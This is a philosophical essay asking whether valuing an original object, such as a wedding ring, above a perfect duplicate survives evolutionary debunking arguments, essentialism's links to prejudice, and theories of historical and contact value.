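Americans and Indians both value a moon rock above its copy. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that agreement like this stops being evidence for an attitude once there is an evolutionary explanation for it, because people would share the attitude whether or not it was justified. Otherwise, he thought such explanations neither support nor undermine an attitude. Kahane (2011) disagrees, arguing in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that learning where a belief came from can leave a person with no justification for holding it.

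An argument that a belief or preference loses its authority because of what caused it is a debunking argument. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds the same reasoning in disputes about religion, color, mathematics and morality. Kahane gives it a general form with two premises and a conclusion, which a critic could apply to originals like this:

1. People believe that an original is more worth having than a perfect duplicate because of some psychological tendency.
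2. That tendency would make them believe this whether or not originals really were more worth having.
3. So they are not justified in believing it, unless they have some other support for it.

Kahane compares this to deciding what to believe by flipping a coin. The belief may happen to be true, but a person who remembers how she got it can't reasonably keep it. This conclusion concerns only justification and doesn't show that the duplicate is just as good. A critic who believes that it is may have got that belief in an equally unreliable way.

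To establish the first premise, a debunker has to show that the tendency explains the belief so fully that good reasons played no part, including any the person found later. Finding a cause that has nothing to do with the belief's truth isn't enough, because every belief has some causes like that. Kahane's example is that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which is no objection to the theory of relativity. Similarly, someone who first kept a ring out of superstition may have found better reasons to keep it over thirty years of marriage.

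### Where might the preference come from?

Psychologists have proposed several causes, though mostly for essentialism about kinds. Cimpian and Salomon, in *The inherence heuristic*, describe a quick rule of thumb that people use without noticing. When people wonder why girls wear pink, they draw on whatever facts come to mind fastest. Those are usually facts about pink and about girls, not about the past, so people conclude that pink is a delicate color that suits girls. Yet in 1890 the *Ladies' Home Journal* told readers to use blue for girls and pink for boys. Similarly, something about orange juice seems to suit the morning, but Americans drink it at breakfast largely because California growers had a glut of fruit and advertised heavily. Cimpian and Salomon think young children build essentialism out of explanations like these.

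If someone asks the ring's owner why it is special, the heuristic could lead her to think first of the ring itself and conclude that something in the gold makes it special, rather than the history of a marriage. But the heuristic does not easily explain why she would care about the ring's past, because Cimpian and Salomon expect people who rely on it to overlook past events. Their proposal also concerns patterns, and a single ring isn't a pattern, so applying it here involves some guesswork.

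Other researchers, including the anthropologist Scott Atran, trace essentialism to an innate mental module that evolved for reasoning about living things. On this view, people later extended it to human groups. Gelman objects that children also expect samples of gold or salt to share hidden properties, and that there is no evidence that they essentialize animals before they essentialize gender. She also rejects the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that people picked up essentialism from modern science and Western philosophy, because essentialism appears before formal schooling and in many kinds of society. Even if the module exists, a system for reasoning about living things does not readily explain why someone would refuse a copy of a ring.

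Avoidance of contamination is closer to the case. Paul Rozin, the psychologist who pioneered research on contagion beliefs, sees them as a legacy of a biological defense, as Hood reports in his reply to Bloom in the Boston Review. People who avoided the belongings of the sick would have caught fewer diseases, even if they knew nothing about germs. This explains disgust at a killer's sweater better than it explains the appeal of a film star's, because a defense against infection gives people no reason to seek contact.

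People also need to keep track of individuals. A mother has to know which infant is hers, and someone who lends a tool has to know which one to ask for back. A habit of treating lookalikes as distinct could easily extend from these cases to keepsakes. In her reply to Bloom, Gelman suggests that attention to objects' history may be a biological adaptation.

In her fuller account, *Childhood Essentialism*, Gelman proposes that essentialism arises when several general capacities converge on the same category. Children assume that events have causes, so they look for a hidden button when a device behaves strangely. They defer to adults, for example when told that a legless lizard is not a snake. They expect things that share some features to share others, and they rely on something like the inherence heuristic. They also use an object's history to decide who owns it, what it is worth and even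 what to call it. Gelman grants that the exact list is open to debate, but she thinks each capacity is useful by itself and none evolved to produce essentialism.

If this is right, attention to history contributes to essentialism rather than resulting from it. People's essentialist errors about tigers or castes are then weaker evidence that preferring an original ring is also an error. A child can go wrong when she combines attention to history with an assumption about hidden causes, yet still be right when she uses history alone to remember whose cup is whose.

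A debunker may not need to choose among these causes. Kahane points out that the particular evolutionary story doesn't matter so long as some story of that sort is likely, and that a trait that arose by accident would be even less likely to reflect the truth about what is valuable. But some of these causes would give the owner a false belief about the ring and others would not, and that difference matters in the ring's case.

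### Believing something false about the ring

A debunking argument succeeds against an essence-based preference, but the lack of evidence for a hidden ingredient is already most of the reason to reject it. Explaining where the preference came from helps when the owner answers that she can simply feel that the duplicate lacks something. She would probably have that feeling whether or not her husband's touch had left anything in the gold, so the feeling isn't evidence that it did.

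In *Essence and Natural Kinds* (2013), the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie made a similar case against Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who had argued that kinds such as water have essences that scientists discover. They relied partly on intuitions about imaginary cases, such as that a liquid with a different chemical makeup would not be water even if it looked and tasted the same. Leslie argues that these intuitions come from the outlook psychologists find in preschoolers, and that Kripke and Putnam's view seems obvious because of a cognitive bias, not special insight into nature.

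Besides explaining where the intuitions come from, Leslie draws on philosophers of biology and chemistry who argue that the kinds scientists study do not have essences of the required sort. Without that evidence, she would have shown only that the intuitions are weak support for essences, which might still exist. Leslie's argument is a reason to doubt the owner if she says she can sense a hidden ingredient in the ring, but not to doubt that the ring was at her wedding.

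Bloom and Hood, who together ran the experiment with the pretend copying machine, disagree about whether the pleasure people take in originals is a mistake. In his 2015 essay *The Lure of Luxury*, Bloom called the pleasure "genuine and aesthetic, not mostly sensory" and attributed part of it to what people believe about an object's history. He also remarked that we "are not empiricists, obsessed with appearance" (quoted in Chasman and Cohen 2015). Hood calls the preference a bias and thinks that for many people it involves more than the object's history.

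Hood asks readers to imagine holding two books, a biography that details Hitler's atrocities and a cookbook that Hitler used when making schnitzel for Eva Braun. If people reacted only to the association with Hitler, the biography should be worse to hold, but Hood suspects that most people would find the cookbook more offensive, as if they were touching Hitler's hands. He reports no experiment, though his guess is plausible. However, someone who cares about an object's history would also recoil from the cookbook, because Hitler used it and never came near the biography. The example is therefore evidence against simple association, but it doesn't show whether people are reacting to contagion or to history.

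Genuine pleasure can still rest on a mistake. A man may take real pleasure in a letter because he believes his grandmother wrote it, when someone forged it. Bloom's better defense is that people's beliefs about an object's history are often true. Gelman takes him to mean that pleasure in a cherished object's history is appropriate, and she agrees that attention to history can enrich people's appreciation of objects. She objects mainly that the same impulse has supported segregation and discrimination, which is different from saying that people are mistaken about the object.

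Hood and Bloom may both be right, about different buyers. Wilkinson objects that Bloom conflates several things. Bloom's children's baby shoes remind him of a past he actually lived, but a celebrity's possession encourages what Wilkinson calls "spurious intimacy". A man who buys President Kennedy's golf club may come to feel connected to Kennedy, who had never heard of him. If the buyer believes the connection is real, he is mistaken, even if he knows that no trace of Kennedy remains on the grip. The ring's owner has not made that mistake, because she really was married to the man who gave it to her.

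Refuting a false belief also won't always remove the preference. The owner may have wanted the ring first and only later explained why by pointing to her husband's touch. If so, once she accepts that his touch left nothing in the gold, she will lose her explanation but still want the ring.

### A cause that has nothing to do with worth

A more ambitious critic can grant that everything the owner believes about the ring is true. This critic objects that whatever made her care about the ring's past would have done so whether or not a ring's past is worth caring about. If so, her sense that the ring matters is no guide to whether it does.

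Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, makes an argument of this kind about human values as a whole. She lists widely accepted judgments, for example that people have reason to protect their own lives, should repay good treatment, and owe more to their own children than to complete strangers. A creature with the opposite values would run off cliffs and attack its young, so it would leave few descendants. Street thinks our ancestors inherited simpler tendencies, like the pull a bird may feel toward feeding its chicks, rather than finished judgments. The ability to state such judgments and question them came much later.

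Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of everyone's attitudes, including the attitudes they would have after reflection. She presents realists with a dilemma. If natural selection had no relation to the independent truths about value, then most of our values are probably wrong, because a match would be a remarkable coincidence. Realists can say instead that ancestors who grasped those truths had more surviving children. Street considers this bad science, since our ancestors' value judgments would have helped them survive and reproduce whether or not the judgments were true.

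She concludes that realism is the problem. In one alternative she describes, people have a reason to do something if they would still judge that they have it after making their value judgments consistent with one another. Evolution shaped the judgments they start from, but on this view there is no separate truth that those judgments could have missed.

Kahane makes the same point about debunking arguments in general. They depend on what he calls objectivism, which is roughly Street's realism, because the complaint that a process fails to track the truth makes sense only if there is a truth to track. He notes the odd consequence that a person might have to give up some of her values simply because she had changed her mind about what values are.

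Even if objective values exist, the ring's owner can also reply that she isn't making a claim about them. Unlike a belief, which is supposed to match the facts, a preference doesn't have to match anything. Someone who learns about the California growers' advertising should stop believing that orange juice is naturally suited to the morning, but has no reason to stop enjoying it at breakfast.

This reply has limits, because a preference can deserve criticism without being false. A woman who learns that an advertiser made her want a diamond may well resent it and stop wanting one. But she would be giving up the preference because she objects to manipulation, which is a value of her own, and not merely because the preference had a cause. The reply is also less useful to a museum curator who thinks it would be wrong for anyone to destroy a painting and keep a perfect duplicate, because she is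 making a claim about what everyone has reason to do. If she thinks that claim holds regardless of anyone's attitudes, Street's dilemma applies to it.

Even then, the critic has to explain why the argument does not also discredit other attachments. Parents' special concern for their own children has about as clear an evolutionary explanation as any human attitude. Kahane writes that if any evolutionary debunking argument succeeds, the one against this kind of partial concern must. A critic who dismisses attachment to the ring because of its origin should therefore also dismiss a mother's refusal to exchange her daughter for a perfect duplicate. A daughter needs care and a ring does not, but this difference doesn't explain why the mother wants this particular daughter, since the duplicate would need care just as much.

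Some philosophers would accept part of this result. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, thinks that impartial concern for everyone escapes debunking because natural selection would not have produced it. Kahane responds by imagining a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Telling him that his own grass is nothing special would not give him a reason to count all the grass in the world. Likewise, if evolution discredits concern for one's own family, extending that concern to strangers does not justify it. Kahane adds that the beliefs that pleasure is good and pain is bad are among the most obvious targets for debunking. A critic who has to give up those beliefs can hardly argue that the owner would be better off saving the plumber's bill.

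Kahane considers the middle course of lowering our confidence in each value according to how much of it evolution explains. That would lower our confidence in parental love more than in attachment to rings, because evolution explains parental love far better.

The same kind of explanation may also discredit the critic's premise that two rings alike in every present respect must be equally worth having. Perhaps that premise seems obvious because the inherence heuristic directs attention to what a thing is like now and away from its past. This is speculation, but Kahane says that even the plausible evolutionary explanations in this literature are far from detailed enough.

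### A useful habit in the wrong place

A critic can avoid these difficulties by making a more modest argument about unusual cases. Keeping track of originals is usually sensible, because copies are often worse in ways a buyer can't see. But a perfect duplicate has no flaws to worry about, so someone who still insists on the original may be following a generally useful rule in a case where it doesn't help.

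Some preferences clearly fit this description. In her reply to Bloom, Gelman mentions a national survey in which many people said they would be uncomfortable drinking from a sterilized glass that a person with AIDS had used a few days earlier. Anyone who refuses such a glass to avoid infection is mistaken by his own standards, because he wants to stay healthy and refusing does not help. The same is true of a shopper who wants only to cure a headache and pays extra for a famous brand when the cheaper tablets are identical.

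In both examples the person wants what the habit is good for, but what a habit evolved to do can differ from what a person is trying to do. Parental care evolved because it helped people's own offspring survive. Adoptive parents give the same care to a child who does not carry their genes, and they are not making a mistake, because they are trying to raise a child, not to spread their genes.

The critic therefore has to find out what the owner wants. If she prefers the original ring only because a copy might have inferior gold or careless engraving, an atom-for-atom duplicate should satisfy her, and insisting on the original would be a mistake. If she wants the ring that was on her hand at the wedding, the duplicate doesn't give her that, even if it would serve the purposes that first led people to keep track of their belongings.

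If her motives are mixed, a critic can reasonably ask her to set aside any half-belief about her husband's touch and any vague distrust of copies. She may still want the ring because it was at the wedding. To criticize that motive, the critic would have to argue that it is a bad reason to want a ring, and no explanation of how people came to care about the past can show that.

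## Does essentialism's link to prejudice count against valuing originals?

A critic can also object to the way of thinking behind the owner's preference. People who think that races or castes have hidden inner natures are more likely to be prejudiced against those groups. The critic argues that if the same way of thinking makes the owner want her original ring, her preference is suspect too, because thinking that misleads people about groups may also mislead them about objects.

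This argument assumes that essentialist beliefs about groups cause prejudice rather than merely accompany it. It also assumes that those beliefs come from the same habit of thought as people's attachment to particular objects. Psychologists have studied the link with prejudice much more thoroughly than this supposed shared habit.

### Does essentialism about groups cause prejudice?

People who hold essentialist beliefs about a group tend to view it more harshly. The largest body of evidence here concerns gender. In *Relationship Between Gender Essentialism and System-Justifying Beliefs*, Rossi and Caricati (2025) combined 327 results from 51 studies with 29,252 participants. They compared the belief that biology fixes gender for life with beliefs that make the existing social order look legitimate, including sexism.

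Their average result was a Fisher's z of 0.391, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.334 to 0.448. Fisher's z is a transformed correlation that is easier to average across samples. This value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, so differences in gender essentialism statistically account for about 14% of the variation in the other beliefs. The link was stronger for sexism and similar attitudes than for a general preference for hierarchy. Overlapping questions may explain part of that difference, since someone who thinks women are naturally gentle could agree with statements on both a gender essentialism scale and a sexism scale.

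In five studies reported in 2008, Melissa Williams and Jennifer Eberhardt found that when people thought of race as biological, they accepted racial inequality more readily and were less interested in getting to know people of other races. These effects were mostly independent of how prejudiced the people were. Apparently a person can tolerate inequality because it looks natural, without disliking anyone. Gelman describes a similar pattern in a study she worked on, where adults with stronger essentialist beliefs were more supportive of policies that separate groups. These included bathroom rules that disadvantage transgender people, but also single-sex classrooms meant to help.

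Correlations like these don't show what causes what. Pauker (2017) improved on a single survey by following people over time, and found that decreases in race essentialism were correlated with decreases in modern racism, a subtler form of prejudice than open hostility. But something else, such as new friendships, could have reduced both.

Experiments are more informative because researchers can change the essentialist belief and see what follows. In BOLD's *How child essentialism contributes to prejudice*, the developmental psychologist Marjorie Rhodes explains that she, Tara Mandalaywala and David Amodio found essentialism was associated with more negative attitudes toward Black people among Black and White adults and among Black children, but not among White children. They had expected it to make each group more negative toward the other.

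Mandalaywala, Amodio and Rhodes (2018), in *Essentialism Promotes Racial Prejudice by Increasing Endorsement of Social Hierarchies*, proposed that essentialism makes existing hierarchies look natural, which lowers people's opinion of whoever is at the bottom. They tested this in three studies with 621 people. In two of the studies, they strengthened participants' essentialist beliefs. Both Black and White participants then endorsed hierarchy more, and this increase statistically explained an effect on attitudes toward Black people.

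The experiments give stronger evidence that essentialism leads people to support hierarchy than that supporting hierarchy leads to prejudice. The researchers changed people's essentialist beliefs but, as far as the reported design shows, did not separately change their support for hierarchy. People who support hierarchy may already have been more prejudiced.

In an experiment in *Public Health Messages and Weight-Related Beliefs*, reading that weight can change had no detectable overall effect on prejudice against fat people, even though the results showed a statistical chain of this kind. People who read the message scored 0.73 points lower on essentialism, and each point lower went with 0.04 points less prejudice. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.03, with a confidence interval that excludes zero.

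Experiments with children also give mixed results. Diesendruck and Menahem (2015), in *Essentialism promotes children's inter-ethnic bias*, read stories to 48 Jewish Israeli six-year-olds. Children who heard a story that encouraged essentialism about ethnicity drew a Jewish and an Arab character farther apart than children who heard other stories, and drew the Jewish character with more positive emotion. This is a direct effect, but in a small sample. Rhodes and other colleagues led some of 127 young children to think in essentialist terms about a made-up group. Those children shared fewer resources with its members but did not come to dislike them.

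The clearest evidence against a causal effect comes from Bailey and Knobe (2023), in *Biological Essentialism Correlates With (But Doesn't Cause?) Intergroup Bias*. They expected to confirm that biological essentialism increases bias. Across studies with 1,903 participants in all, they changed people's essentialist beliefs. People with stronger beliefs also put more emphasis on groups, stereotyped more and, in the study that measured it, were more prejudiced. But they found no evidence that strengthening the beliefs caused any of this.

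A short experiment could easily miss the effect of growing up in a town where everyone thinks of race this way. But prejudice could also lead to essentialism. Gelman describes Diesendruck's proposal that motives such as dominance and the need to belong first bias people against other groups, and essentialism follows. A person who already wants to keep another group out would find it convenient to believe that its members can't change.

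There is strong evidence that essentialism accompanies prejudice, but mixed evidence that it causes it. The case for a causal effect is stronger for accepting inequality than for disliking people.

### How the same belief can lower prejudice

Essentialism is sometimes linked to less prejudice. In *Why does social essentialism sometimes promote, and other times mitigate, prejudice development?*, Peretz-Lange (2021) reports that essentialism promotes children's early prejudices about race, ethnicity and gender but reduces those about sexual orientation, weight and illness.

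She attributes the difference to causal discounting, the tendency to give less weight to other explanations once one seems sufficient. Suppose a child notices that one group in her town is poor. If she decides that its members are poor because of what they are like inside, she will be less likely to think about bad schools or employers who won't hire them. Because of her essentialism, she misses an injustice and thinks less of the group.

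The competing explanation for sexual orientation is often choice. Someone who believes that gay people were born gay is less likely to think they chose to be, and so has less reason to blame them if he disapproves. Similarly, a child who thinks a classmate's body is naturally large may stop attributing it to greed or laziness. On this account, essentialism's effect on prejudice depends on which explanation it replaces.

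The part about blame has some direct support. Bailey, Knobe and Newman (2021) found that telling people that members of a group shared a biology reduced blame for wrongdoing, while telling them that the members shared values did not. The part about injustice has weaker support. In *Verbally Highlighting Extrinsic Causes of Novel Social Disparities Helps Children View Low-Status*, Peretz-Lange and Muentener (2021) drew children's attention to outside causes of a group's disadvantage, and the children mentioned such causes more often. Their attitudes did not change significantly overall, though exploratory analyses suggested an effect on whom they wanted as friends.

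Body weight also fits Peretz-Lange's account less well than that account suggests. In the experiment with health messages, weaker essentialism went with slightly less prejudice, not more. Both results could be right if they concern different beliefs. Believing that a person can't help being fat removes blame, but believing that fat people are a different sort of person does not. *How Mindsets Can Mitigate or Sustain Prejudice* describes a similar model, in which telling people that a trait can change increases blame but also weakens the belief that those who have it are a distinct kind.

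Dolan (2024) reports in *New research reveals the double-edged effects of essentialist beliefs on political bias* that Crystal Hoyt and colleagues found such a split in American politics. In six studies with 2,231 people, those who thought that ideology is fixed showed less prejudice against the other party. Those who thought that Democrats and Republicans are fundamentally different showed more, even though people who hold one belief tend to hold the other. But *Lay belief in biopolitics and political prejudice* (2017) reports that people who attributed ideology to biology were more prejudiced, even after controlling for demographics, religion and politics. This unresolved disagreement makes it hard to defend a general claim that essentialism breeds prejudice.

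The exceptions also illustrate why a belief's effects on prejudice are not evidence of whether it is true. If believing that people are born gay makes someone kinder, that does not make the belief more likely to be true. Similarly, we know that race essentialism is false from genetics, not from the harm it does. To prove that the ring's owner is mistaken, a critic therefore needs evidence that essentialism leads to errors.

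### Do both come from one habit?

Race essentialism does involve errors, so the critic could drop prejudice and argue from those errors alone. That argument still requires the same habit of thought to underlie both race essentialism and the preference for originals. Mandalaywala and colleagues call essentialism a "domain-general cognitive tendency", meaning that people can apply it to many subjects, in a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Group Identity Essentialism and the Endorsement of Social Hierarchies*. This helps the critic, but a tendency that covers tigers, gold and castes might still cover only kinds of thing, and not individual objects such as an original painting.

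Gelman links essentialism to valuing originals more specifically, through attention to history, one of the capacities she thinks combine to produce essentialism. This attention may explain why children believe that a raccoon can never become a skunk, and it also affects how they value objects. If she is right, the two kinds of thinking share an ingredient, which is a weaker connection than both coming from the same habit. A shared ingredient doesn't make essentialism's link to prejudice a reason to reject valuing originals.

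Even essentialist beliefs about kinds are only loosely related to one another. Gelman reports that describing adults' answers statistically takes at least two or three separate factors. Six- to eight-year-olds who learn that a characteristic is inborn do not conclude that it can't change. Different aspects of essentialism also predict stereotyping and consumers' judgments to different degrees.

*When the Minority Thinks "Essentially" Like the Majority* reports that Black participants' belief that White people's behavior is biological predicted prejudice, but their belief that White people's bodily features are biological did not. If two beliefs about the same group can differ this much in whether they predict prejudice, there is little reason to assume that beliefs about races will go together with feelings about original objects such as rings.

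Philosophers have long had separate words for what these two kinds of thinking are about. A thing's quiddity is what kind of thing it is, and its haecceity is what makes it this particular thing. The title of one reply to Cimpian and Salomon, listed in Cambridge Core's *Crossref Citations*, calls quiddity and haecceity "distinct forms of essentialism". The shared word "essentialism" leaves open whether one psychological process produces both kinds of thinking.

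A direct test would ask people whether races or genders have fixed inner natures, then how much they would mind exchanging various objects for perfect duplicates. The objects should include a celebrity's sweater, a wedding ring and a moon rock, because contagion beliefs probably matter most for the sweater. If people who believed more strongly in fixed natures were more reluctant than others to exchange the sweater, but not the ring or the rock, that would link those beliefs to contagion rather than to attachment to originals in general.

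Such a correlation could have another cause, such as religious upbringing. An experiment like Bailey and Knobe's would be more useful. Researchers could weaken people's essentialist beliefs about race and then ask whether they would accept a duplicate of the ring. If one habit produces both the beliefs and the attachment to the original, people might become more willing to accept the duplicate. If only the beliefs changed, the critic would have to explain why the same habit still produced the attachment.

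### Members of a kind and particular individuals

Prejudice and attachment also treat individuals differently. A landlord who turns away a tenant for being Roma sees him as one more member of a kind, and would have turned away his cousin for the same reason. A woman who refuses to accept a duplicate of her friend believes nobody can replace that friend, however similar.

She can't be relying on what kind of person her friend is, because the duplicate is exactly the same kind of person. The two rings are also the same kind of thing, so category essentialism alone would leave their owner indifferent between them. Animals are a less clear case, because people who think a tiger has to be born a tiger might deny that a machine could make one.

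According to Gelman, the central assumption of essentialism is that categories are as real as individuals. People assume that dogs as a kind exist regardless of what anyone thinks, just as a particular dog called Fido does. On this description, the mistake about castes is to treat a human invention as if it too existed regardless of what anyone thinks. The owner of the ring does not make this mistake when she distinguishes one ring from another, because there really are two rings.

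People who treasure particular things can still be prejudiced. A man can refuse to part with his grandfather's medals and also despise immigrants. He might treasure the medals partly because of what he believes about his nation. But then those beliefs explain his prejudice, and he could give them up and still keep the medals.

The critic's comparison works best for contagion, the belief that contact passes on something of a person's inner nature. In caste practice, someone may refuse a cup because a person of low caste has drunk from it. He believes that people of that caste have a bad inner nature and that some of it has passed to the cup. An admirer who thinks a film star's sweater contains something of the star makes a similar assumption about contact, though about an individual and not a group. So does the ring's owner if she believes that her husband's touch left something in the gold.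 Since the assumption is wrong about the cup, she has some reason to doubt it about the ring.

### What a shared cause would show

Even if researchers found that one mental habit produces both race essentialism and attachment to originals, comparing that habit to a lying witness would be misleading. A habit can be reliable for one purpose and unreliable for another, whereas a witness who lies once may lie about anything. For example, people judge how far away a mountain is partly by how hazy it looks. They make mistakes in unusually clear air, but that gives them no reason to doubt that the chair across the room is nearer than the wall.

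Gelman points out that essentialism also encourages people to look for hidden structure, as chemists do. If the critic rejects every use of a capacity because one use is harmful, she has to reject much of chemistry as well as the preference for the original ring, and she probably doesn't want to.

If prejudice and the preference for originals share a cause, that would be a good reason to check whether the ring's owner makes an error like the one people make about groups. With race, people wrongly believe that an inner nature fixes how others behave. An owner who prefers the original ring because they think its gold holds something hidden makes a similar error, but one who prefers it for its history does not.

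The critic might answer that treating an heirloom as special can do harm even if the owner has made no mistake, because it may strengthen a habit that people later apply to races. This causal claim would need its own evidence. When Bailey and Knobe strengthened people's essentialist beliefs about groups, they found no sign that those people became more prejudiced, so it would be surprising if valuing an heirloom had that effect.

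It also seems possible to change how people think about groups without changing how they feel about objects. BOLD reports Rhodes's view that children may use basic mental machinery to form essentialist beliefs about race, but whether they do depends on where they grow up. Between the ages of four and eleven, race essentialism increased among children in Massachusetts but not among those in Hawai'i, where communities are more diverse. In Israel, Jewish and Arab children at integrated schools became less essentialist about ethnicity as they got older, even as they became more aware of it. Integrated schooling doesn't require children to give up their attachment to particular objects, such as a favorite blanket.

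## Can a thing's history be a good reason to value it?

A critic who grants that the ring's owner believes nothing false must still show that a ring's past is a bad reason to value it. One simple argument starts from the idea that, usefulness aside, a thing's value depends only on what it is like in itself. The original and the duplicate are alike in themselves and equally useful, so on this view they are equally valuable, and the owner has no reason to prefer either.

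This argument treats two distinctions as one, which the philosopher Christine Korsgaard separated in a 1983 article. A thing can be valuable for its own sake or as a means to something else. It can also owe its value to its internal features or to its relations with other things. Something could therefore be valuable for its own sake because of its relations. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, gives the example of Princess Diana's dress, crediting it to Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. It probably wrote no better than other pens of its day, and a perfect duplicate would write just as well but would lack the original's connection to Lincoln.

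Someone could reply that the pen matters only as a means, because seeing it moves people and teaches them about emancipation. But a duplicate that everyone mistook for the original would do both just as well, so anyone who would still rather the original survived must value it for some other reason. A critic may not share that intuition, and the examples don't prove him wrong. They do undermine his simple argument, though, because he can no longer take for granted that two things alike in themselves are equally valuable for their own sake.

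Even a consequentialist, who thinks people should always do whatever produces the most value, can accept this. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that consequentialists can count historical significance as making a thing more valuable for its own sake. If a ring's private history can do the same, the owner who keeps the original is keeping the more valuable ring. Classical utilitarians can't say this, because they think only well-being is valuable for its own sake.

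But every pebble has been somewhere, so the owner still has to explain why having been at a wedding adds anything to a ring.

### What could history add?

Carolyn Korsmeyer, a philosopher of art, thinks being near the real thing gives people a valuable kind of experience. In *There is no aesthetic experience of the genuine*, Windsor retells one of her examples. In 2009 the Library of Congress displayed Lincoln's draft of the Gettysburg Address, and people queued to see it. When the library displayed a facsimile that looked identical to the naked eye, nobody queued. Korsmeyer describes the experience of the real thing as "a shiver, a thrill, a poignant acknowledgement", and she attributes it to touch. She thinks visitors who touch an old object, or stand within reach of it, become connected, through touch, to the people who touched it before.

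This sounds like contagion, and Matthes notes in *Authenticity and the Aesthetic Experience of History* that Korsmeyer herself uses the phrase "magical thinking" when discussing it. But a chain of contact can be a fact even if nothing passes along it. The original ring touched the hand of the man who put it on the owner's finger, and the duplicate didn't.

Touch explains less than Korsmeyer hopes. In *Things*, a review of her book, Contesi discusses an objection by Greg Currie. In Currie's example, Picasso paints a picture but hardly touches it except with his brush. A minor artist gives him another picture, which he wears all winter to keep warm. He has touched this one far more, yet people would surely value his own more. Contesi replies that Picasso's might just be the better picture, and suggests comparing it with an indistinguishable copy that someone else painted and Picasso later handled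 as much as his own. If touch were what mattered, the copy should be equally valuable, but Contesi predicts that even Korsmeyer would prefer the one Picasso painted.

Windsor instead objects to her claim that people experience an object's genuineness. Anything can be genuine under one description and not under another. The facsimile, for example, is a genuine facsimile but not the genuine Address. Visitors who admire the Address are therefore admiring the fact that Lincoln wrote it, and calling it genuine only confirms that he did.

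Thomas (2021) made a similar point earlier in *Authenticity and Contact Value*. Fans of Hemingway care whether a typewriter was authentically his, but not whether it is an authentic Royal Quiet Deluxe. Thomas concludes that authenticity is only a "qualifier" of value, like the condition of a vase. Good condition makes a beautiful vase more valuable but adds nothing to a worthless one. Windsor rejects even this comparison, because a fake Rolex is not a Rolex at all, rather than a Rolex in worse condition. This dispute makes little difference to the ring's owner, who can say she values the ring because it was at her wedding, without using the word "authentic".

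In *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, Matthes (2013) thinks that people value historical objects for their connection with the past. A visitor to Gettysburg, for example, can walk on the ground where the battle was fought. This connection explains why crowds gather to see the Gettysburg Address and not one of Lincoln's socks. Touch alone can't explain the difference, because Lincoln touched both, but the socks have little to do with what people admire about him. Matthes also denies that such objects have to be irreplaceable, since another object can sometimes offer the same connection. A widow who lost her wedding ring might be consoled by her husband's, which was also at the wedding, but a duplicate of hers could not console her in that way because it wasn't there.

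But one of Matthes's examples seems to support the case for the duplicate. A science museum in Vermont plays recordings of how the local birds would have sounded at different times in the past. The museum made the recordings recently, but listeners can still feel transported to another century. If a reconstruction can do that, a duplicate ring might bring back the wedding just as vividly as the original. In a good reply that Contesi reports, Korsmeyer says that objects like the ring embody the past, which is different from reminding someone of it. A photograph might remind the owner of her wedding better than either ring, but she could still want the ring that was there.

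Thomas broadens Matthes's idea beyond the past. He says an object has "contact value" when it connects a person, in a way she wants, to something she cares about. He describes three kinds of connection:

- **Causal:** the object physically interacted with the person or event, or was part of it. The original ring was on the owner's hand at the ceremony.
- **Teleological:** someone used or made the object for a purpose. The couple used the ring to get married.
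- **Symbolic:** the object stands for something. The ring stands for the marriage.

The duplicate has neither the causal nor the teleological connection to the wedding, but it could come to symbolize the marriage if the owner saw it that way. Thomas thinks symbolic connections are often weaker than the others. If so, a duplicate might give her some comfort after a loss and still be a poor substitute. He also thinks that a causal or teleological connection has to be real, so a lamp that people wrongly attribute to Florence Nightingale only seems to connect its owner to her.

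Matthes's and Thomas's accounts rely on facts about what happened, which a historian could in principle check, and neither requires a hidden ingredient. A critic can still ask why anyone should want such connections. Thomas answers briefly that people want to be close to what they love or admire, and that getting something we like is generally good for us unless something undermines the liking, such as brainwashing or deception about its benefits. That exception would seem to cover a fan who wants a film star's sweater only because he thinks it contains something of the star, but not the ring's owner. A critic who doubts that wanting a thing makes it good will want a further reason, which Thomas doesn't really supply.

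Thomas also admits he can't say exactly what the three kinds of connection have in common. He is sure that weighing the same as Lincoln doesn't give a rock any special value, and that seems right. His list may therefore describe what people happen to care about without explaining why they should.

### When the replacement would be slightly better

A perfect duplicate is no better than the original except perhaps in price, so the original's owner gives up little by refusing it. But suppose the machine could make a ring with purer gold and a finer stone only by melting the original. If history merely adds some value to a ring, a large enough improvement in the materials would outweigh it. Many people think they would have a reason to keep the original even if the new ring were somewhat more valuable, all things considered.

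G. A. Cohen, the philosopher with the favorite eraser, defended that thought as a general principle. His view, value conservatism, is that there is reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when something somewhat better could replace it. He argued that someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly finer one cares only about how much beauty there is, when he should also care about the statue itself. Cohen called the statue's value particular value and distinguished it from personal value, which a thing has because of someone's relationship to it, as his eraser had for him. He also thought that people should accept some of what they find in life as given. But he allowed that a large enough improvement could outweigh the reason to preserve something.

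The ring's value is mainly personal, while Cohen wrote mostly about particular value. His view of particular value also helps the owner less than it seems to, because it favors whatever valuable things exist, and the duplicate exists too once the machine has built it. Cohen's principle would then be a reason to keep both rings from the furnace, but not a reason to wear one rather than the other.

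Nebel doubts that Cohen's reasoning supports the principle. Someone who cares about Princess Diana's dresses for their own sake may have no special reason to regret losing one while acquiring another that is connected with Diana in the same way and to the same degree. Nebel also points out that nobody has reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, or to cling to a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one is available.

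In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book, Bader (2013) raises a problem for the idea that things have extra value because they already exist. Suppose an old statue is worth 10 units, plus 3 because it already exists, and a new one would be worth 12. Keeping the old statue looks better, by 13 to 12. But if someone makes the swap anyway, the new statue also gets a bonus for existing. If that is also 3, the new statue is worth 15, and people who were right to oppose the swap should now be glad of it. Bader thinks Cohen would do better to say instead that existing things have a status that people must respect.

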